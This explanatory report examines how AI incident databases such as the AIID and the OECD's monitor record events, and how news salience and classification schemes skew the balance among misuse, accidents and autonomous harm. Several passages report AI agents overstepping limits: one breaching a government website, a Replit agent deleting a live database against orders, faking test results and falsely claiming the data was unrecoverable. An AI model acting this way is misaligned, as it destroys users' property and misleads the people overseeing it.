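# Selection and reporting biases in AI incident data

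## What do AI incident databases record, and how does an event get into one?

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system plays a part in actual or alleged harm. Examples include a fraudster forging documents with a chatbot, a delivery robot crashing into a bus shelter, and police arresting the wrong man because of a facial recognition match. Several organisations record such events in public databases. People often use the totals to judge how dangerous AI is or which of its dangers matter most.

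Those totals come mostly from news coverage. American law requires the aviation industry to report its accidents to the Federal Aviation Administration, but AI companies have only recent and narrow reporting duties. The people who built the AI Incident Database (AIID) therefore started with events notorious enough for the popular or research press to cover. The AIID's *Initial Collection Methodology* asks users to treat the collection as representative of "public incidents", a smaller set than all the incidents that have happened.

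The two best-known collections of AI incidents are the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Both try to group all coverage of an event under one entry. The AIID uses people to do this, while AIM uses software.

### The AIID, a catalogue edited by hand

The Responsible AI Collaborative is the steward of the AI Incident Database (AIID), according to the database's *Contact and Follow* page. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment that implicates an AI system. Because harm need only be alleged, editors record what sources claim without ruling on it, and a pending lawsuit can support an entry. A near harm is an event in which the system started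 a chain of events that could easily have caused harm if something outside the system had not intervened. A robot moving dangerously until a worker cuts the power is a near harm, but a robot detecting its own fault and shutting down usually is not.

An editor checks each submitted source against five criteria. It must describe a specific event, and that event must involve an identifiable AI system. The system must have helped to cause the harm, so that the outcome would probably have been different without it. The harm, or credible near harm, must go beyond ordinary inconvenience. At least one source must support the essential facts. Much of what people would call AI failure does not meet all five criteria. Examples include a chatbot outage that annoys thousands of users, an invented citation that a lawyer catches in a private draft, and a laboratory demonstration of an attack that nobody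 has carried out. Some of this material goes into the database as an "issue", the AIID's word for harm that has yet to occur or come to light.

The database distinguishes reports from incidents. A report is one source document, typically a news article. An incident is the editors' own summary of an event, with every report about it attached. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) analysed a copy of the database with 1,405 incidents and 6,787 reports, or nearly five reports per incident.

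The AIID's collection began with links compiled by Yampolskiy and Olsson. A research assistant, Sam Yoon, searched Google for key words from those links and read the promising results on the first three pages. Since then the material has come from submissions, most of them from a small group of people. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions, of which 123 named contributors sent 4,932 (84%, or about 40 each). An unknown number of anonymous contributors sent the other 934. Most contributors told the AIID that they submit incidents they happen to come across in articles. Some also set up keyword alerts or use translation tools to find coverage in other languages. An event is therefore much more likely to enter the database if one of these 123 people reads a source that covers it.

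One person's choice of where to look can change what an incident database records. Atherton (2026), the editor's report in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists 148 incidents that the database gained between May and July 2026. After coming across reports of AI-generated videos around an election in Kosovo, he worked backwards through the local press. At least 15 of the new incidents concern Kosovo, including 14 of the 25 that he groups under political and civic influence operations. He warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurred. His search preserved local reporting that the international press had mostly passed over, but it also added a group of election manipulation incidents that would be missing if he had spent those weeks on hospital software.

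Mengesha and colleagues, writing in about May 2026, reported that the AIID held 1,460 incidents. By the end of July, its incident numbers had reached 1,618. Editors retire duplicates, so the number of live entries is slightly lower, and about 1,600 is the safer figure.

### AIM, a monitor run by software

An OECD expert group on AI incidents developed AIM with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. The OECD's announcement of AIM described incidents in the media as "only the tip of the iceberg", so it did not claim that the database was complete. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, or property, communities or the environment. It defines a hazard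 as an event that could plausibly lead to such an incident. The AIID counts near harm as an incident, while AIM counts it as a hazard, a category that also covers much else.

AIM's entries come from Event Registry, a news platform that processes over 150,000 articles a day and clusters them by event. AIM retrieves the clusters with AI-related tags, such as "machine learning" or "self-driving car", about 1,000 a day. A small language model discards the ones that look irrelevant, and a larger model uses summaries to sort the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify the individual articles, and if most articles about an event get a different label, the event takes that label. Another model writes a title, a summary and details such as the type of harm, using three articles from the highest-ranked outlets. Finally, the software compares the new event with the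 ten most similar existing ones, and a model determines whether to merge it with any of them.

Machine-generated labels can also be inconsistent. In the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the generated summary of a 9 November 2026 entry on AI-assisted cybercrime in Hyderabad mentions significant financial fraud, but the entry is labelled a hazard, with the explanation that no harm has occurred.

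Mengesha and colleagues counted 14,530 entries in AIM, made up of 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. In November 2026 the monitor's page listed a total of about 18,935, without separating incidents from hazards. The OECD's description of its method includes two growth rates, around 10 entries a day in one place and an average of 30 in another. The total grew by some 4,400 entries in roughly half a year, or about 25 a day, which is closer to the higher rate, but some of that increase may come from the OECD's continuing work on older material.

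More than a third of the 14,530 entries were hazards, which can be remote from any event. Two hazards from 10 November 2026 are a forecast that Germany may lose 800,000 jobs to AI over 15 years and a report that Microsoft was lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre components. Neither would pass the first of the AIID's five questions. Anyone who quotes AIM's full total as a number of incidents is counting hazards as well.

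### One event, several entries

AIM's daily run covers events from one to four days old and adds articles to an event for up to four days. Most coverage appears in that time, but a death may lead to a lawsuit a year later and a settlement a year after that, and the OECD acknowledges that the software is likely to treat later articles as a separate event. For instance, an entry dated 10 November 2026 reports that Australia is to establish an AI regulator after an OpenAI agent breached the website of an Australian health department. The breach took place in June, but the entry has the November date and is labelled an incident.

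Mengesha and colleagues searched AIM for American cases in which conversational AI systems had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The search returned 8 entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and articles that described a general pattern rather than a single event, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

A single entry can also cover many harms. Incident 1585 in the AIID covers Discord's automated moderation, which reportedly banned more than 8,000 users over harmless images. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The paper describes a tension between treating the scandal as one incident and treating it as one for every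 family. The total number of incidents therefore depends on what editors count as one incident, as well as on which events are missing.

### Misuse, accident and autonomous harm

To compare kinds of danger one has to sort the entries by cause. Three categories serve here.

Misuse is harm that a person intentionally causes with an AI system. For example, Christopher Woolcott used ChatGPT to forge documents for a fake £154 million takeover bid for Touchstone Exploration, hoping to move the company's share price, and a British court convicted him.

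An accident is unintended harm from a system that failed or that someone wrongly relied on. In March 2026, for example, a Serve Robotics delivery robot reportedly failed to detect glass and crashed into a Chicago bus shelter.

Autonomous harm occurs when an AI system, in pursuit of a goal, takes harmful actions that neither its user nor its developer authorised. An example is the OpenAI agent that broke into the Australian health department's website.

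The last two categories are the hardest to tell apart. In November 2026 AIM listed the case of William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, who asked Anthropic's Claude to do a routine editing task and lost a year's worth of lecture notes. He had not authorised the deletion, but according to the available account the system made a mistake, so the case counts as an accident. If the system had deleted the files as a step towards completing the task, knowing it had no permission to do so, the case would count as autonomous harm. News stories seldom include enough technical detail to show which of these happened. Autonomous harm is probably the smallest category, so a few doubtful cases can change its size considerably.

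Neither database sorts its entries into quite these three categories. Atherton and McGregor offer editors three overlapping perspectives (misuse, failure and security), and an agent that exceeds its instructions could fall under failure or security. AIM has a field for the level of autonomy, but it records how much a system does without a human in the loop, not whether anyone authorised what it did. AIM gives the label "high-action autonomy" to both the rogue agent in Australia and a proposed Bulgarian system for flagging disability decisions, even though the Bulgarian system would act as the law prescribed. A researcher who wants to know what share of entries falls into each of the three categories has to read and sort them, or have a model do it.

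### Six filters between an event and its entry

In an appendix, Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a database as a funnel with six filters: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope. The loss of Professor Baude's notes passed through all six.

Detection depends on whether the harm is noticeable. The professor had lost a year of notes and a syllabus, which anyone who teaches from notes would notice. If the assistant had silently dropped one paragraph from page 140, the professor might not have found out until the middle of a lecture, if at all.

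Next, somebody has to recognise that AI caused the harm, a step called attribution. The files disappeared during a task Claude was carrying out, so the cause was plain. It is far less plain to someone whose loan application fails. Mengesha and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model that penalises residents of certain postcodes, where no one notices the pattern because each applicant sees only their own refusal.

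To be recorded, an event must leave a trace that survives, such as a log, a saved conversation, a complaint or a witness's account. In Baude's case, enough survived for a news story. A company that deletes its logs after 30 days can lose the only evidence that an agent did something odd.

Then the record has to reach someone who will make it public, a step called disclosure. Whether this happens depends partly on people's positions and incentives. A law professor who loses his notes to a chatbot has a good story and nothing to fear from telling it, while a payroll clerk with the same loss may tell her manager, who may not want to tell anyone else.

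AIM captured a news story only if Event Registry covered the outlet and gave the story an AI-related tag. The AIID captures one only if a contributor comes across it and submits it. One database can therefore capture an event that the other misses, which is one reason their contents differ even though both rely on news reports.

Finally, the event must fit the database's definition of an incident. Baude's files were recoverable, but AIM's classifier still labeled the loss as harm to property and entered the case as an incident. An AIID editor would have to decide whether a recoverable loss goes beyond ordinary friction. Atherton and McGregor accept a case in which lawyers later corrected a court filing, so his case might well qualify.

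An event must pass all six filters to reach the database, so its chance of being recorded is the product of its chances of passing each filter, given that it passed the earlier ones. If every filter lets through 80% of the events that reach it, 26% get into the database. At 60% per filter, less than 5% do. Events with the 80% rate are 1.33 times as likely as those with the 60% rate to pass any single filter, but 5.6 times as likely to pass all six, so a large overall disparity doesn't require a large one at any stage. This is what Mengesha and colleagues mean when they write that the biases compound multiplicatively.

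The 26% figure holds only if the events in a category are all alike, which they rarely are. Suppose that half the events are so conspicuous that they pass every filter, while the other half have a 60% chance of passing each one. The first filter still lets through 80% overall, but the events that remain are then mostly conspicuous ones, so later filters remove a smaller share. In this case 52% of the category's events enter the database, and 96% of those entries come from the conspicuous half. The record looks fairly complete but gives a poor picture of the category's typical event.

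### What a recorded count consists of

The chance of passing all six filters is an event's recording probability. It is one of three quantities that, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, a raw count mixes together. Another is exposure, the amount of opportunity for harm, which one might measure in users, conversations or miles driven. The third is the frequency of harm per unit of exposure. As a formula:

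recorded count = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × recording probability

or R = E × h × q. Take an invented case with 10 million conversations, one harmful outcome per 100,000 and a recording probability of 2%. There are then 100 harmful outcomes and, on average, two entries. If the next year brings four entries, usage may have doubled, or the system may have become twice as harmful, or journalists may have become twice as attentive. The count alone cannot tell these apart, and for that reason Mengesha and colleagues estimate exposure separately.

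Where one event can produce several entries, q is better read as the average number of entries per event, which can exceed 1. The product doesn't count entries that describe no event, such as composite narratives and forecasts, so these have to be added to it.

For the balance between categories, the important result comes from dividing one count by another. Give two categories the subscripts 1 and 2:

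R₁ / R₂ = (E₁ × h₁ × q₁) / (E₂ × h₂ × q₂)

Exposure times harm per unit of exposure is the true number of harmful events, N. Substituting N for E × h gives

R₁ / R₂ = (N₁ / N₂) × (q₁ / q₂)

The recorded ratio equals the true ratio times the ratio of the recording probabilities. Exposure is no longer a separate term, so one can reason about the balance of events without knowing how many people use AI, but one cannot learn from that balance how dangerous a single use is. The recording probabilities matter only relative to each other.

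The following numbers are invented. Suppose 1,000 harmful events occur in a year, and the database is most likely to record misuse and least likely to record autonomous harm.

| Category | True events | True share | Recording probability | Entries | Share of entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 600 | 60% | 5% | 30 | 75% |
| Accident | 300 | 30% | 3% | 9 | 22.5% |
| Autonomous harm | 100 | 10% | 1% | 1 | 2.5% |
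| Total | 1,000 | 100% | 4% on average | 40 | 100% |

In this example, six cases of misuse occur for each case of autonomous harm. Misuse is five times as likely to be recorded, so the database contains 30 cases of misuse for each case of autonomous harm. Autonomous harm makes up 10% of events but only 2.5% of entries. A category's share of entries equals its share of events multiplied by its recording probability and divided by the average recording probability for all events. For autonomous harm, that is 10% × 1% / 4% = 2.5%.

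If the database instead recorded 3% of the events in each of the three categories, it would hold 18, 9 and 3 entries. It would miss 97% of events, but the shares would still be 60%, 30% and 10%, as in reality. Undercounting distorts the shares only if some kinds of event are less likely to be recorded than others, so showing that a database is very incomplete does not show that its shares are wrong.

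The averages in the table don't show how much small counts can vary from year to year. If each of the 100 autonomous events in a year has a 1% chance of being in the database, independently of the others, then none of them will be recorded in 37% of years. In those years, the category will appear empty to readers.

Selection can also overstate the share of autonomous events. If misuse and accidents were recorded at the same rates as before, but stories about rogue agents appealed to journalists so much that 10% of autonomous events got in, the database would hold 10 of them among 49 entries. That is about 20%, twice their true share, whereas the same hundred events produced 2.5% of entries in the earlier case.

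## What balance between misuse, accident and autonomous harm do the records show?

A research project at MIT labels about half of the incidents in the AIID "intentional". Most of the others are failures and mistakes. In a breakdown of 988 incidents, the label closest to autonomous harm covers fewer than 1%. These are uncorrected shares of entries, and they change considerably with the wording of the labels.

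### How the MIT tracker sorts incidents

The labels come from the AI Incident Tracker, a project of the MIT AI Risk Initiative that covers 1,600 AIID incidents, according to the initiative's *How is AI harming us?* Mylius (2025) described the method he developed for it in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*. The software sends the reports about an incident to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, which writes a summary, lists the harms and chooses the risk labels. In a second request, the model rates the severity of each harm using only the structured list of harms, because Mylius found that commentary in the articles contributed to errors. The model chooses the risk labels, including who or what caused the harm, in the first request, when its input may still include a headline like "AI goes rogue".

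Three of the labels form the causal taxonomy, defined on the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page. "Entity" is the main cause according to the source, and can be Human, AI or Other. "Intent" is Intentional if the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal, Unintentional if it was unexpected, and Other if the case is unclear. "Timing" separates risks that arise before deployment from those that arise once end users have the product. The taxonomy's designers wrote it for risks they had extracted from existing documents, so it fits actual events a little awkwardly. A second taxonomy sorts incidents by subject into seven domains, such as discrimination or malicious use, and more than 20 subdomains.

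The MIT AI Risk Initiative's latest summary tags about half of all incidents as intentional and 2% as pre-deployment. The largest domain is malicious actors, followed by AI system safety, failures and limitations. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation make up the vast majority of incidents in the malicious actors domain. The most common purpose of the systems involved is generating deepfake video.

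The share of incidents classed as intentional rose every year from 2021 to 2025, as did the share that the MIT AI Risk Initiative attributes to humans rather than AI. The share attributed to lack of capability or robustness fell over the same period. Incidents involving video, voice and image generators have multiplied since 2022 and now account for around half of reports. Deepfakes and scams also make good news stories, which may explain part of the shift. An older version of the trends page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Timeline*, already showed the rise in intentional harm, but it isn't independent confirmation because both versions use the same classifier.

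Accidents can make up a smaller share of incidents even as their number rises. If accidents rose from 100 to 120 while misuse rose from 50 to 120, the accident share would fall from 67% to 50%.

The breakdown on the AIID's page covers 988 incidents, of which 416 (42%) are intentional. If the tracker still labels those incidents the same way, roughly six in ten of the 612 incidents outside the breakdown must be intentional for the overall share to reach half. The rise from 42% gives a sense of how fast the mix is changing.

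### Other counts of generative-AI incidents

In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) sorted incidents by hand and found a broadly similar share of misuse among generative-AI systems. They combined the AIID with the AIAAIC repository, another manually reviewed collection of AI incidents and controversies, and kept the 499 incidents in which generative AI was at fault. They labelled each incident with every "failure mode" that had contributed to it, so their counts overlap.

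Malicious use was the most common failure mode, with 198 incidents (40%). In total, 301 incidents (60%) arose from how people used the system. These also include undisclosed or unwelcome use (80 incidents), such as students cheating, and improper use (23), such as professionals failing to check the output. Hallucination contributed to 56 incidents (11%). A lawyer filing invented citations counts as both hallucination and improper use, because the harm required both a false output and a failure to check it.

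The balance between misuse and accidents depends heavily on the type of output. Hallucination was prevalent in the 219 incidents involving text, while malicious use was the most common failure for every other type. A sample with more deepfakes will therefore show a larger share of misuse, and one with more chatbots a larger share of accidents.

Velázquez and colleagues used language models to classify 639 incidents involving AI systems of all kinds and found that most harms were not malicious. Li and colleagues attribute the contrast with their own findings to generative AI. That fits the tracker's trend, since its share of intentional incidents rose as generative AI spread. But Li and colleagues coded incidents by hand and used different categories, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the gap comes from the technology.

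Some incidents fit none of the three categories well. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) covers 202 privacy and ethics incidents from 2023 and 2024 and attributes many to poor organisational decisions and breaches of the law. For example, a company that trains a model on people's photographs without their consent acts deliberately, but it isn't trying to hurt anyone, and the system works as designed. Li and colleagues coded 86 incidents (17%) as involving problematic data collection and use. The share of misuse or accidents could move by up to 17 percentage points depending on how a coder classifies these incidents.

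Li and colleagues report 14 failure modes, none of which is an AI system acting on a goal of its own. They list only the modes they applied at least once, so in effect they counted no cases of autonomous harm.

### What "AI" means as the responsible entity

The AIID's page lists 699 incidents under "AI" as the responsible entity, 281 under "Human" and 8 under "Other". The "AI" category, 71% of the total, covers any risk that arises from a system's own decisions or outputs, including harmful content. A biased credit score or a mistaken face match can therefore count as "AI" even though the system had no aim beyond the task it was given. The 71% should not be read as the share of incidents caused by AI systems acting on their own.

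Combining two fields doesn't isolate autonomous harm either. The page has 416 intentional incidents, but only 281 incidents with a human as the entity and 8 with "Other", so at least 416 − 281 − 8 = 127 incidents, or 13% of the total, must be both "AI" and "Intentional". Some of these may not involve an AI system acting on its own plans, because the definition of "Intentional" also covers a system that people programmed to deceive or to show bias.

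The subject labels give a much smaller figure. Subdomain 7.1, "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", is the closest match for autonomous harm. Of the 261 incidents in its parent domain, 253 are in subdomain 7.3, lack of capability or robustness. That leaves eight for the other four subdomains, so 7.1 can account for at most 0.8% of the 988 incidents. The breakdown omits about 600 incidents that the tracker covers, so it may miss many of the recent ones involving AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or command line.

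The share of misuse also depends on which field defines it. It is 42% if misuse includes every intentional incident, but 29% if it includes only the 283 incidents in the malicious-actors domain. At least 133 intentional incidents belong to other domains.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, has labelled incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) by "autonomy level". These levels describe human oversight, according to the database's *CSETv1 Charts* page, and do not measure autonomous harm. At level 1 the system operates with no simultaneous oversight. At level 2 it acts while a person watches and can override it, and at level 3 it only makes suggestions, which a person chooses whether to follow. A spam filter that runs overnight is at level 1 even if it does exactly what its owner wants. An agent that deletes files against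 orders while its user watches is at level 2.

### Three events under each scheme

Three well-known events show how much the choice of classification scheme matters. In early 2024 fraudsters used deepfakes of executives in a video meeting to persuade an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong to transfer about $25 million. The meeting was pre-recorded, according to OECD's *AI Deepfake CFO Scam Nets HK$200 Million* (2024). In April 2025 a 16-year-old in California died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI. In July 2025 a Replit coding agent deleted a live database belonging to the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, who had repeatedly told it to make no changes.

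| Event | MIT entity and intent | MIT subdomain | CSET autonomy level | Category by cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake scam | Human, Intentional | 4.3 Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 3 | Misuse |
| Chatbot conversations before a suicide | AI, Unintentional (or Human, if one blames the use) | 5.1 Overreliance and unsafe use | 1 | Accident, though OpenAI alleges misuse |
| Coding agent deletes data | AI, Unintentional | 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness | 1 or 2 | Autonomous harm or accident |

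The classifier assigned all three subdomains, as well as the entity and intent labels for the scam and the deletion. The other cells come from applying each scheme's definitions to the reported facts, and another coder might fill some of them differently.

The scam on the AI Incident Database's *Incidente 634* page is easy to classify as misuse, because people planned the harm and used an AI tool to carry it out. The page labels it Human and Intentional, and it counts as misuse under every classification scheme.

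The suicide is harder to classify. The AI Incident Database labels it, and a second ChatGPT case, as overreliance and unsafe use. That label belongs to the human-computer interaction domain, so a reader who compares only the malicious-actors and system-failure domains will miss both deaths. OECD's *Lawsuit Filed After Teen Suicide Linked to ChatGPT Responses in California* (2025) reports that OpenAI denies responsibility, claiming that the teenager misused ChatGPT and that it repeatedly encouraged him to seek help. His parents allege that it gave him harmful information and assisted with a suicide note. If they are right, a safety failure contributed to the death and "accident" is the better label. Even if OpenAI is right that he broke its rules, classifying the case as misuse would group it with scams and forgeries, which would tell a reader very little about either.

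The Replit case matters most for the share of autonomous harm. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* page reports that the agent also fabricated test results and wrongly claimed that the data could not be restored. The classifier labelled this a lack of capability, but subdomain 7.1, which covers systems that act against their users' goals, would also fit. *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), from the OECD's monitor, AIM, attributes the deletion to the system's "malfunction and misuse", although nobody had meant to lose the data.

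The deletion was clearly unauthorised, but it is much less clear that the agent was pursuing a goal. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had run unauthorised commands and panicked at empty query results, according to Fortune (2025). A language model can give a fluent account of its conduct whether or not the account is true, so the reply is weak evidence of what went wrong. The AIID's editors link the case to one in which Google's Gemini command-line tool deleted a user's files after misinterpreting a sequence of commands. The Replit case is an accident, like the loss of Professor Baude's notes, if the agent made the same sort of mistake, and autonomous harm if it knowingly broke the rule to get its task done.

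An invented database of 100 incidents illustrates the effect on totals. It contains 60 deepfake scams, 30 chatbot cases like the one in California and 10 deletions by agents working without supervision. Coders would label 60 incidents "Human" and 40 "AI" in the MIT entity field, and would put the same 40 at level 1, "fully autonomous", on CSET's scale. Sorted by cause, at most 10 incidents are autonomous harm, and none are if the deletions were mistakes. Misuse accounts for 60, or 90 if coders accept OpenAI's description for every chatbot case. Counting every "AI" or "level 1" incident as autonomous harm would therefore overstate it at least fourfold, even though every label is correct.

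### How far one can trust the labels

CSET has two annotators classify each incident independently. Others review their work, and CSET checks a random selection again before publication. In Li and colleagues' project, two team members trained on a random 10% of the incidents, coded the rest separately and discussed every disagreement until they reached consensus. The final labels therefore don't show how often they initially disagreed.

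The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study of the tracker's classifier. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified 10 incidents and then agreed on consensus labels. The initiative compared eight language models with that consensus, including Claude Sonnet 4, the tracker's current model. For the causal taxonomy, every model agreed with the consensus more often than the reviewers had initially agreed with each other.

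That result is less reassuring than it sounds because the initiative combined the causal labels for entity, intent and timing into one exact-match score, the proportion of labels that are identical. Nearly every incident happens after deployment, so the timing labels are easy to match. A program that answered "AI, Unintentional, Post-deployment" every time would match 75% of the labels on the AIID's page.

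A statistic called kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when coders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would predict. If two coders each choose "post-deployment" 97% of the time, they would agree on about 94% of incidents by chance, so an observed agreement of 96% gives a kappa of only 0.31.

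For the two scales whose categories have a natural order, the initiative measures agreement between reviewers with a version of kappa. The reviewers scored 0.31 on severity of harm, which it classes as "fair", and 0.56 on the risk levels in the EU's AI Act, which it classes as "moderate". A model that matches the human baseline on severity is matching people who often disagree. On the EU levels, four of the eight models initially did worse than chance. Staff then rewrote the instructions, after which Claude Opus 4.6 reached the human baseline on all five taxonomies. They tested the new instructions on the same 10 incidents they had used to write them, which tends to inflate the result. The initiative plans to hold back a separate set of incidents in future.

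The tracker's pages give different impressions of how reliable its labels are. The main page says that "a systematic validation study has not yet been completed". The pages with the charts describe the classifier's agreement with expert consensus as comparable to the agreement between two independent experts, and refer to a forthcoming article. The pilot is consistent with both statements, but it covered only ten incidents and was not a systematic study, so someone who sees only the charts may trust them too much. In 2025, Mylius gave a more specific warning about the severity ratings. Spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents might have a rating one or two points away from a human's.

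News reports may also be harder to classify than technical ones. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) tests a ranking of security risks against 6,639 incidents, with three language models voting on each label. Only 342 of the incidents, all from AIAAIC, read like journalism, and the paper warns that these were measured less reliably than the security incidents. Most of the AIID's reports are also journalism.

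Labelling errors distort the count of the smallest category most. If 16 of the tracker's 1,600 incidents are truly autonomous harm, and the classifier finds 12 of them but wrongly gives the same label to 2% of the others, it adds about 32 false cases. The total is then 44, nearly three times the true number. The same error rate would add only 16 false cases to a category of 800. A test of that classifier on ten incidents from other categories would produce no false positives about four times in five.

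## Which AI harms does the news cover, and which does it pass over?

Only events that reach a database can be labeled, and most get there because a journalist thought them worth a story. Media salience means the features of an event that make journalists likely to report it. Where one kind of harm has more of these features than another, media salience distorts the recorded balance between misuse, accident and autonomous harm.

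### What makes an AI event a story

Richards, Benn and Zilka point out in *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) that published incidents tend to be surprising or controversial. Mengesha and colleagues sort events into three classes by how likely they are to enter a database.

The news is most likely to cover harms that are acute, dramatic, new and clearly caused by AI, and that happen to an individual who speaks English, has resources and is willing to talk. Coverage is also more likely when the harm involves a consumer product, a regulated sector or a fashionable subject. Examples include an American chatbot's shocking output that goes viral until the company issues a statement, and a fatal autonomous-vehicle crash that a regulator investigates.

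In the moderate class, people notice and record the harm but struggle to attribute it to AI or have reasons not to disclose it. Mengesha and colleagues include in this class algorithmic bias cases that victims pursue in court, incidents that academic surveys uncover, and terrorism cases that governments suppress for national security.

Slow, subtle and diffuse harms get little news coverage, and they often fall on marginalised or remote people. One example is a credit model that penalises certain postcodes, especially in a country where few people speak English. No single applicant can afford to pursue the case, no journalist takes it up, and the lender eventually replaces the system without anyone naming the pattern.

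These classes are a judgement about how the filters work. Mengesha and colleagues attach no probabilities to them, so each feature needs its own evidence.

A case from Westfield, New Jersey, which Richards and colleagues trace in detail, shows how speaking out can bring an AI harm into the news. In 2023 students reportedly circulated AI-generated nude images of girls at their high school. The police never recovered an image. But one parent wrote to the others, parents organised meetings and demanded a response from the school, and the local council acknowledged the matter. British outlets then began to cover it. Of the 163 reports that the AIID's editors tagged as public responses, 21 were about this case. A similar case at a school whose parents stayed silent might never have been recorded.

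Death affects coverage even more. For 2025, Mengesha and colleagues found 12 AIID entries about chatbots that encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. Six concerned individual people, three described safety tests and three were composite stories. The researchers estimate that American users had about 4 million such conversations that year. The estimate is rough because it applies OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every chatbot. Most of those conversations probably led to no injury, but the gap between six individual cases and 4 million conversations suggests that a dangerous answer rarely becomes news until somebody gets hurt.

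News coverage of an AI harm can fall as its novelty wears off. *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024), a student project that was not peer reviewed, grouped the AIID's reports by topic and year. In 2015 and 2016 the main subject was racism and sexism in search algorithms, with robots and self-driving cars also prominent. Robot stories declined after 2018, probably because robots were no longer news, since factories and shops were still using them. By 2019 reporters had turned to subjects such as predictive policing, and in 2023 ChatGPT and image generators became the main subjects. Self-driving cars remained a distinct cluster throughout, which fits the idea that deaths and official investigations can keep a subject in the news after its novelty has gone.

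Famous companies also attract news coverage. Richards and colleagues found that in 35% of incidents, one of 16 large technology firms had developed or deployed the AI system, though such firms also have the most users.

### Coverage and harm: the case of causes of death

Deaths are recorded almost completely, so researchers can compare news coverage of them directly with the record. Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic (1979), in *Newspaper Coverage of Causes of Death*, compared coverage in two American local papers with mortality statistics. Disease killed about 16 times as many people as accidents did, yet the papers ran more than three times as many articles about accidental deaths, or roughly 48 times as many per death. Disease killed almost 100 times as many people as homicide did, yet homicide had about three times as many articles, or nearly 300 times as many per death.

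Each of these figures is a ratio of recording probabilities, like q₁ / q₂ in the earlier formula, but for articles instead of database entries. To illustrate a ratio of that size, suppose that 1 in 20 AI harms is sudden and dramatic, and that reporters are 48 times as likely to cover a dramatic harm as any other. Dramatic harms would then make up 5% of events but 72% of the entries in an incident database (48 of every 67).

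The factor may not carry over to AI harms, because Combs and Slovic studied two local papers in the 1970s and few AI harms are deaths. The direction of the bias does carry over. Journalists passed over slow, common causes of death even when they killed many people and were recorded on death certificates, and a harm like a biased credit score has no such record.

Nobody can repeat the comparison for most AI harms, because no register of them exists to compare with the news. The AIID's designers envisaged the number of reports attached to each incident as a measure of interest, but Richards and colleagues decided against using it to measure media attention. When they downloaded the database on 10 March 2025, it held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, with between 1 and 58 reports per incident. Often one prolific submitter adds most of the reports on an incident, so the total depends on that person's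 effort and may be low even for a widely covered incident. One such submitter told Richards and colleagues, in an informal conversation, that the search ended when new articles stopped adding anything interesting or when time ran out.

### Slow harm gets articles but few entries

Newspapers do write about gradual harm. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, searched a global news archive for English-language articles on AI published between January 2022 and October 2024 by outlets in the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. After removing aggregators and press-release sites, they had 178,172 links but could download only 31,252 of the articles, since many of the others had been taken down or were behind paywalls. OpenAI's GPT-4o identified 20,935 that described some effect of AI. A language model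 then sorted the negative effects into the seven MIT domains that the incident tracker also uses.

Socioeconomic and environmental risks, such as job losses and AI's energy use, were the most common subject, whereas the largest domain in the tracker is malicious actors.

Much of that difference probably arises when incident databases select which stories to include. The AIID accepts only specific events, such as a scam with a date, a victim and a sum of money, while articles about AI and employment usually describe trends. AIM keeps some of the trend stories as hazards, like the forecast of lost German jobs, so a reader who counts only its incidents will miss them. The comparison is imperfect because Allaham and colleagues' sample leaves out paywalled journalism and ends in October 2024, while the tracker includes the surge of deepfakes since then. The sampled articles also discuss risks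 that had not yet harmed anyone. Even so, a small number of database entries on gradual harm does not show that the press ignored it.

Coverage also varies with an outlet's political leaning. Among American outlets, those on the right gave most prominence to malicious actors and misuse, and those on the left to socioeconomic and environmental risks. The papers that supply the most AIID reports include the *Guardian* and the *Washington Post*, which most observers place left of centre. If the pattern holds for them, relying on these papers lowers the share of misuse in the AIID, and its high share has some other cause.

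Media attention also shifts over time among subjects such as synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts AIM's news reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of the coverage. Some shares rise, some decline and some come and go. Marko Grobelnik, Slovenia's digital champion at the European Commission, described one of the intermittent patterns at a summit in New Delhi. "Before elections, you get a spike," he said, according to Business Standard's *Global coordination, clear standards key as AI scales* (2026). People do make more political deepfakes before an election, but reporters also look harder for them, and the spike alone doesn't show how much each contributes.

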